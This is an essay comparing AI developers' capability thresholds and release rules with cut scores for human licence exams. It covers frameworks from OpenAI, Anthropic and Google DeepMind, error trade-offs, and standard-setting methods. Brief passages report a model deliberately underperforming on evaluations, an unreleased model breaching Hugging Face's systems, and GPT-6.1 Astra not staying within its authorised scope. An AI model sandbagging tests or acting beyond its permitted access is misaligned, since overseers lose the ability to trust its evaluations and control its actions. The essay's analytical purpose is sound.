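# Capability Thresholds for Releasing AI Models, Compared with Single-Score Cutoffs for People

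## What a test cutoff decides, for a person and for an AI model

A cut score, or cutoff, is the test score at which the decision about the test-taker changes. Schools, licensing boards and employers have used cutoffs to admit or reject people for about a century, and researchers know the faults of the practice well. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. Most frameworks contain something similar to cutoffs, called capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how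 badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI compared it to a test score for people, calling it "our closest approximation of model IQ".

In the United States, for example, a nursing graduate must pass the NCLEX-RN, an exam run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), to work as a registered nurse. A computer revises its estimate of the candidate's ability after each answer, measuring it in logits, or units of log-odds. The exam-preparation site Open Exam Prep gives the pass line as 0.00 logits for registered nurses and −0.18 for practical nurses, who take a separate exam. Testing can stop once the estimate is certain enough for a decision. The candidate learns only whether she passed or failed, and if she failed she gets no licence. According to NCSBN (2022), when the board voted in December 2022 to keep the pass line unchanged, its president described the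 line as an appropriate measure of safe and effective entry-level practice.

An AI example is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Google trained it to find and fix software flaws, a skill that is also useful to attackers. The Indian Express, in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, reported that Google therefore limited the model at first to trusted cyber defenders and planned to widen access as it improved the guardrails. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins its discussion of cybersecurity with threat models, meaning who might misuse the model and how. It then covers an assessment against the company's "critical capability level", elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training), outside testing and a conclusion, in that order.

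OpenAI ties its safeguards to named capability levels. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in March, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model to have the safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity.

### From an ability to a yes or no

A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure, as distinct from the score. For the nursing exam, it is something like the ability to care for patients without harming them. A board cannot observe every graduate on a ward for a year, so it asks them questions about patients instead. This makes the exam a proxy test, which measures something easier to measure in place of the ability itself. AI developers also use proxy tests, because they cannot let a model attack a hospital's network to find out whether it could break in. They give it staged exercises instead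 and draw conclusions from those.

Test scores can change a lot without a comparable change in the ability the test is meant to measure. In April 2023 NCSBN introduced a version of the NCLEX that put more emphasis on clinical judgment, but it kept the same passing standard. The pass rate among first-time, US-educated candidates rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s new to NCLEX*. The 2023 graduates were probably not that much safer as nurses than the 2022 graduates. Perhaps the new questions suited them better, or their schools had prepared them harder for a widely publicized change, but the pass rates alone are not enough to determine the cause.

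In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie distinguish a performance level descriptor, which describes what a student at a given level can do, from a cut score, which is the number of points the student must earn to demonstrate it. An AI capability threshold is usually a descriptor. For example, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. To turn that description into a cut score, somebody still has to choose the tests and decide what result on them counts as reaching the threshold.

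A test cutoff turns a continuous ability into a pass-or-fail verdict. On the logit scale, a candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. If the difficulty is exactly at the pass line, a candidate 0.05 logits above the line would answer correctly about 51 times in 100, and one 0.05 logits below it about 49 times. If the exam could measure ability perfectly, the first would become a nurse and the second would not. No exam can, and Zieky and Perie point out that random fluctuation may decide the result for anyone near a cutoff (the standard error of measurement expresses the typical size of that fluctuation). The verdict also omits how far above the cutoff a candidate or model is. A candidate who barely passes receives the same licence as the best in her year, and a model that barely reaches "High" is classified with one far past it, unless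 the developer has defined a higher level.

### Four possible outcomes

Once there is a line, a verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| True ability | Test verdict | Person taking a licence exam | AI model taking a dangerous-ability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the line | At or above | Rightly admitted | Correct verdict: the developer adds safeguards that the model needs |
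| At or above the line | Below | Wrongly excluded | Missed crossing: the developer judges the model to be below a threshold that it has in fact reached |
| Below the line | At or above | Wrongly admitted | False alarm: the developer treats the model as having crossed a threshold that it has not reached |
| Below the line | Below | Rightly excluded | Correct verdict: the model needs no extra safeguards |

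Zieky and Perie explain that tests pass some people who deserve to fail, and fail some who deserve to pass, because no test is perfectly reliable or valid. Moving the cut score to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so where to set it depends on which error does more harm. Their example is the licensing of airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse, so a cautious licensing board sets a high cut score.

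The dangerous error in testing an AI model is a score that is too low, because the model may then be released without the safeguards it needs, whereas a pilot who should not fly is dangerous when the score is too high. A developer that worries most about missing a model that has crossed the capability threshold will want a low cut score, so that even a modest result triggers the safeguards. A stricter standard for a model therefore means a lower cutoff, the opposite of a pilot's exam.

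False alarms also do harm. Zieky and Perie note that if one of the two errors were harmless, nobody would need a cutoff. A school that lost nothing by passing weak students, for example, could pass everyone. Similarly, a developer that lost nothing from false alarms could put its heaviest restrictions on every model. Google's handling of Argon suggests that restrictions do harm, because guardrails that hinder attackers also hinder the people who repair the software. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes the company as saying that trusted defenders and its own teams would get the model without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full defensive ability.

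Sometimes the tests do not show which row a model belongs in. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi reviewed Google's documents in October 2026 and observed that the summary of the safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". A developer that applies the safeguards anyway accepts more false alarms to miss fewer crossings.

### Who gains from a high score

A nursing candidate will study for months to get a high score, but a developer whose model scores high on a test of dangerous ability faces extra work and a later release. OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses in the safeguards and hardening them, with general availability planned for some weeks after the preview. In its November essay, OpenAI wrote that its September pause in training and evaluating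 its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure and was arguing for shared standards at the time, but such a pause almost certainly puts a developer at some disadvantage.

An exam board can assume that candidates are trying their best, so it concentrates on catching those who cheat to raise their scores. Because of this reversal, the worry with an AI model is a score that is too low. The people who try to elicit the model's full abilities usually work for the developer, and if they don't try hard enough, the result looks the same as it would for a safe model. The developer also tends to choose the tests and interpret the results, whereas a nursing candidate does neither. Outside testing, which Google's report covers separately, is a partial remedy. The model itself may also underperform on purpose, and the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear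 risks includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". People occasionally have the same incentive, such as a reluctant conscript at an army medical, but licence exams rarely have to allow for it.

Under these conditions, it is easy to suspect a company of aiming low. In July 2026 the newsletter mtslive, in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, suggested that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's Mythos models had become a level to avoid, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just below it. This is a guess about motive, since a company slightly behind its rival would also be expected to score slightly lower. If OpenAI did aim low, it gained little, because the US government still asked it to limit the first release to approved partners, as mtslive also reported.

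The incentive is only partly reversed for AI developers, because they sell ability, and some dangerous abilities are closely related to ones customers pay for. Google advertised Argon's skill at finding and patching critical vulnerabilities, and Hindustan Times reported that it tied with two rivals for the top score, 68%, on CWE-bench v1, a test of repairing security flaws. A company in that position wants a high score on that test and a low score on a related test of dangerous ability, but it can't easily weaken the model for the second without lowering its score on the first. The incentive to score low is probably stronger for abilities that few customers would miss, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

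### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is one of three kinds of limit in use or under discussion for AI models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how the three differ.

Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have had them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

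A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and places heavier duties on their providers.

Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Each is harder to measure than the one before, but closer to what people care about. Anyone can count training operations, at least roughly. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that a compute limit may let through small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. Capability is a better guide to risk, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model,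 how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer who considers whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely that is, may set the threshold too strictly.

Nobody can yet estimate risk well enough to limit it directly. There are few past incidents, the worst events are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split, since companies know their models and governments know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then map how ability could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it from day to day. Basing thresholds on a common measure of risk also helps keep them consistent. Without one, a company may unknowingly set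 its biology and cyber thresholds at quite different levels of danger.

Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds requires the same risk estimates that are too unreliable to use directly. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and say that risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it. The Frontier Model Forum also treats capability thresholds as the workable compromise. Its agreement is not independent confirmation, because its brief cites Koessler and colleagues several times and the Forum represents companies that would be subject to the limits.

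### Why organisations use cutoffs at all

Cutoffs treat nearly equal cases differently and rely on a proxy measure. Organisations keep using them because judging each case individually also has faults.

The most obvious advantage of a cutoff is that it saves work once it has been set. Zieky and Perie estimate that setting cutoffs for reading and mathematics tests in six school grades would take 312 days of judges' time and 96 days of staff time, but classifying each additional student then takes a single comparison. The saving is smaller for AI because every new model needs a new round of testing (Google's safety report on Argon runs to 217 pages, by thezvi's count). Testing for an ability still takes less work than estimating the resulting harm from scratch.

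A fixed line also treats people alike and lets them see the rule before it applies to them. The test-preparation company Kaplan tells nursing candidates that the passing standard will stay the same through March 2029. According to NCSBN (2025), panels of judges were due to meet in July and September 2025 to recommend the standards for the 2026 exams, and the board was to evaluate them that December, months before the new test plans took effect. A critic who thought the line too low had time to object before anyone passed or failed by it. For AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum adds the practical reason that safeguards against severe risks may take a long time to build, and a company that knows the threshold in advance knows when to start. Without a threshold, it argues, decisions may become ad hoc.

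Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to argue, after finding a risk, that it is acceptable. Setting a limit beforehand prevents this, but it also gives companies a reason to produce a lower risk estimate, and uncertain methods leave room to do so. They make this point about risk estimates, but it seems to apply, somewhat less strongly, to capability tests too. A nursing candidate at −0.05 logits can't change the passing standard or re-mark her own paper, whereas an AI developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides the result, so much depends on how tightly its own rules bind it.

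## How AI developers' release rules turn a threshold into a decision

A nursing board needs only a score and a pass line to decide, but an AI developer's safety framework involves more steps. The developer first identifies its threat models, then writes down the level of ability at which severe harm becomes plausible, and tests for it. Company officers judge whether the model has reached that threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company then releases the model, restricts it or holds it back.

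In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. It found capability thresholds in nine of them. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none.

### From threat models to written thresholds

The most common threats that developers consider are models that help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks or automate AI research at the level of a human expert. Some companies also consider models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm through one of those paths.

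If nobody has thought of a threat, there will be no threshold or test for it, and this weakness seems to be common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

In the table below, Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, except that the Critical level for cyberattacks follows the plainer wording in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post about its GPT-6 Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, but it still used the existing levels to classify Astra in September. Google DeepMind's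 thresholds come from version 3.0 of its framework, the version in METR's comparison.

| Domain | Developer | Threshold | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, continual searches for ways around the safeguards, and security controls |
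| | Anthropic | Novel weapons: the model replaces the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| | OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
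| | OpenAI | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| | Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Protection of the model's weights and limits on its use |
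| Cyberattack | Anthropic | None | None under this policy |
| | OpenAI | High: the model automates cyberattack work. Critical: it finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | As for OpenAI's biological and chemical levels |
| | Google DeepMind | The minimal abilities needed for severe harm through cyberattacks | As for its biological and chemical level |
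| Automated AI research | Anthropic | The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and published reports with outside review |
| | OpenAI | High: self-improvement that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: self-improvement that could open unprecedented ones | As for OpenAI's other levels |
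| | Google DeepMind | The minimal abilities needed for severe harm through machine-learning research | As for its other levels |

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the frameworks combine limits on use with protection against theft.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the version that METR compared in 2025 covered cyber operations. Anthropic may still address the risk, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety and says it may take precautions in cases the policy does not cover. But outsiders cannot point to a written level of cyber ability at which the policy requires Anthropic to act.

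### Sentences and scores

Nearly every entry in the table describes something that a model could do or help someone do. Applying OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, means comparing what a novice could achieve with the model to what the same novice could achieve with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a similar baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a model from staying below the threshold just because it is only slightly more helpful than last year's. It also becomes harder to use over time, as fewer people still work the way they did in 2021.

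Anthropic defines some of its terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the specialists whom the model would replace might number in the hundreds. The harm would have to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These footnotes make the terms more precise, but Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it dropped prespecified tests in an earlier version of its rules, it said that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed frequently.

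Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is its most numerical. "Competitive cost" means within a factor of five, and "double the rate of progress" means two years of baseline progress in one. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and that their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two, so the threshold is a gain of around 81-fold in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18-fold.

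Even this threshold depends on judgment. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. It must also judge that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to further acceleration. If AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research and still be below the threshold.

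xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, takes a more numerical approach. In the passage that METR quotes, its framework sets out "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" for malicious use and loss of control. METR names xAI and the smaller developer Magic as the two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. A number has the obvious advantage that two people reading the same result will agree on which side of the line it falls. However, xAI describes its metrics as ones that it "may utilize", so the precision of the number does not carry over to the commitment.

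METR's comparison lists seven companies that say they intend to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing, and neither xAI nor Magic is among them. Without that effort, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, so this comparison does not show that the two companies' numerical frameworks are stricter than the others.

Microsoft instead defends qualitative thresholds, saying they give it flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. That flexibility leaves room for disagreement about where a threshold lies. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on GreaterWrong (a mirror of the forum LessWrong), called OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks vague. It also objected to the requirement that the model automate the work, since AI might greatly help human attackers before it could replace them.

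### Who makes the judgment

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company can decide whether a model has reached a written threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI presented both conclusions as judgments about the evidence, not as the result of a score passing a fixed number.

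The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, reviews such cases. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee these decisions.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after they have approved the report. However, the board and the trust must explicitly approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's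 models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

This gives the most authority to people who also have to worry about the company's revenue and competitors. But Anthropic is unusually clear about who is responsible. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero.

### What a crossing sets off

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it must then judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. According to the GreaterWrong critique, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. A precise capability threshold would not solve this problem, because a company could admit that a model was dangerous and then accept weak safeguards.

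The events of August 2026 give some idea of how much a suspected crossing can disrupt a developer's work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and left a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI expected staff to pause the monitored activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

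*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the capability threshold and the Hugging Face incident of July as causes of OpenAI's actions. In that incident, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done without the incident, but some measures follow directly from the suspected crossing of the threshold. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use after its conclusion of 7 August, and it applied its strictest controls to Astra because the model might be Critical. It did this more than three weeks before it decided that Astra had reached the threshold.

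### Release, restriction or delay

Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. Neither commitment applies when some competitors are close and have not contained the risk, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

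Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it means a developer could delay a model in one year and release the same model in another, depending on its competitors. Grading on a curve is similar, since a student's grade depends on the rest of the class. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

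OpenAI divides a model's progress into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI had still been calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

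GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach the last stage. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI names Astra as an example of a model it held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

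OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and self-improvement. None of them covers failures like GPT-6.1 Astra's, which concerned what the model tended to do. A licence exam has a similar gap, since a graduate who answers every question correctly may still ignore instructions on the ward. A test of ability alone would not have found Astra's problem, even if one counts it as a failure at the safeguards step, because OpenAI's framework includes safeguards against misalignment for High models.

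Other developers come closer to covering it. Google DeepMind has critical capability levels for misalignment, and Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. But Anthropic's threshold depends on whether such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage. Their inclination to do so matters only afterwards, as part of the argument that they are safe.

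### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discloses where it has removed material. At least 200 employees see the full version. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements.

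The timing weakens this check. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the trust. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of that and asks for comments within 30 days. Reviewers can therefore criticise a decision, but the policy does not let them block it. A separate outside review, held roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

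The public sometimes gets only partial information about a threshold crossing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written and human-reviewed article on a Swedish news site, cites a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock-market listing. This second-hand account does not establish which threshold, if any, Anthropic had crossed. Developers also have trouble checking each other. OpenAI wrote in its November essay that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

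The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed attempt here to measure what the frameworks commit companies to. The researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published the score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

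The gap between 18% and 54% suggests that many companies could do better without inventing anything new. This is most true of governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practice reached 75%. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the combined best practice reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

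These percentages rate the companies' written commitments, not how safe the companies are. A company may exceed or ignore its commitments, and the researchers checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria follow a risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos is also an author of the study. A reader who rejects that framework has less reason to accept the scores. Anthropic's 34% predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

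### What the law requires of a threshold

Laws in the European Union and California require more than a voluntary promise from AI developers, but let them write most of the content of their own release rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act.

In the EU, developers can sign a Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the code requires them to define measurable tiers of capability for each systemic risk they identify. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reaches the highest tier has to add another. The tiers may also take account of a model's propensities, so a developer could write one that covered the failure of GPT-6.1 Astra. A tier based on a phrase such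 as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is less likely to count as measurable unless the developer also specifies how it would measure the assistance.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers of thresholds but lets the developer choose them. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to write that they "may consider" pausing at a given test result rather than promise to pause, because they almost certainly can't be caught breaking the vaguer commitment.

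*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Under California's law, companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect this to produce evidence for better rules later.

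Their report makes clear that much depends on implementation. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models, or it would mostly have to trust companies' claims without checking them. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these questions. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the advisers works at OpenAI.

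## How a cutoff is chosen, and whether the choice is arbitrary

California and the European Union largely leave AI developers to choose their own thresholds. Exam boards have been choosing cut scores for much longer, and researchers have devised many procedures, known as standard-setting methods, to help them. By 1986 one catalogue listed 38. All of these methods depend on someone's judgment of how much ability is enough, and researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether this makes the cut scores arbitrary.

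### The Angoff method

William Angoff described the best-known procedure in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. In the version that Zieky and Perie recommend, it works roughly as follows:

1. The board recruits judges, usually 10 to 15, who know the subject and the people taking the test.
2. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone whose ability is only just enough to pass.
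3. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get it right.
4. The judges compare their estimates. Those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and anyone may revise.
5. The board adds up each judge's probabilities, which gives the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and then averages across the judges.

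The table shows three judges' second-round estimates for a ten-question test, taken from an example with 13 judges in Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores*. Each number is how many of 100 borderline candidates the judge expected to answer correctly.

| Question | Most lenient judge | A judge in between | Strictest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
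| 4 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 6 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| 7 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 9 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 630 | 720 | 790 |
| Expected score out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

These three judges average about 7.1, and all 13 average 7.4. Scores on this test are whole numbers, so a candidate needs 8 to pass.

The judges had been further apart in the first round, when the same lenient judge arrived at 5.7 and the same strict one at 8.2. Linn (2003) points out in *Performance Standards* that judges' estimates are no longer independent once they have talked to each other, so agreement in the final round can't show how much a different panel would have differed. The narrower range is therefore not necessarily a sign that the judges were getting closer to the right answer.

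People may also be unable to do what the method requires. In 1993 a National Academy of Education panel studied the method's use in the main US survey of school achievement. The panel found some evidence that judges could not form a stable picture of a borderline student, and it called the method "fundamentally flawed". Linn, who co-wrote the panel's report, acknowledges that several highly regarded measurement experts defended the method.

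### Bookmarks and contrasting groups

The bookmark method requires fewer estimates. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, describe a booklet of questions ordered from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a marker where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below 67%, and the board converts that point into a level of ability. On the nursing exam's logit scale, a candidate has a 67% chance of answering a question correctly when her ability is ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71 logits, above the question's difficulty.

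The 67% is also a choice. If the board used 50% and the judges left their markers in the same places, the pass line would fall by 0.71 logits. Judges who fully understood the change would move their markers to harder questions, which would cancel out the fall, but Cizek and colleagues say researchers still need to study whether judges can use one percentage more accurately than another.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges who know the candidates sort them into competent and not competent, ideally without seeing their scores. The board then picks the score that best separates the two groups, such as the one at which half the candidates are in the competent group. Judging real people seems more natural than guessing about imaginary ones, but the cutoff still depends on the judges' attitudes. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, explains that if judges put doubtful cases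 in the lower group, that group's scores rise and so does the cutoff. In New Jersey, the two groups overlapped so much on an 11th-grade mathematics test that the calculated cutoff passed every student.

Either approach would be difficult to use for a dangerous ability in AI models. A nurse on a standard-setting panel has probably worked with many new graduates, including some who were barely good enough, but someone setting a line on a biology test for AI models has to imagine a model that is only just dangerous, with very little experience to draw on. The contrasting-groups method would require models known to be above the threshold, and for the most severe thresholds there may not be any.

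### How far the lines differ

Good methods often set different cut scores for the same test. If each test had a correct cut score, they should set similar ones. The table gives the share of test-takers who fell below the cut score in several studies. The surgery figures come from Shepard, and the others from Linn.

| Test | What differed | Below the most lenient line | Below the strictest line |
|---|---|---|---|
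| Grade 8 reading | Four methods | Just over 2% | About 29% |
| General surgery | Two methods | 23% | 46% |
| North Carolina reading | Three panels of judges | 9% | 30% |
| North Carolina mathematics | Three panels of judges | 14.4% | 71.1% |
| Kentucky elementary-school reading, "proficient" level | Three methods | 43.5% | 84.7% |

The four methods gave pass marks of 28, 39, 43 and 48 on the 60-question grade 8 test. The North Carolina panels consisted of teachers, school administrators and counsellors, so the differences there may partly reflect what each profession wanted from the schools.

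Linn also cites Richard Jaeger's review of 32 comparisons between methods. In the median comparison, the stricter method failed 2.74 times as many people as the more lenient one. At that ratio, if the lenient method failed 10% of candidates, the stricter one would fail about 27%. The ratios ranged from 1 to almost 30, although the largest ones can be misleading, because a small difference produces a large ratio when the lenient method fails almost nobody.

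Some of the disagreement comes from how a method calculates the pass mark. In a method that Leo Nedelsky proposed in 1954, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and the board assumes that she guesses among the rest. Her chance of answering correctly is then 50% if one wrong answer is left and 100% if none is, with no possible value in between. Judges tend to avoid claiming that every borderline candidate would answer correctly, so they leave a wrong answer in, which lowers the pass mark. Cizek attributes this explanation to Shepard, who notes that studies have consistently found lower standards with Nedelsky's method.

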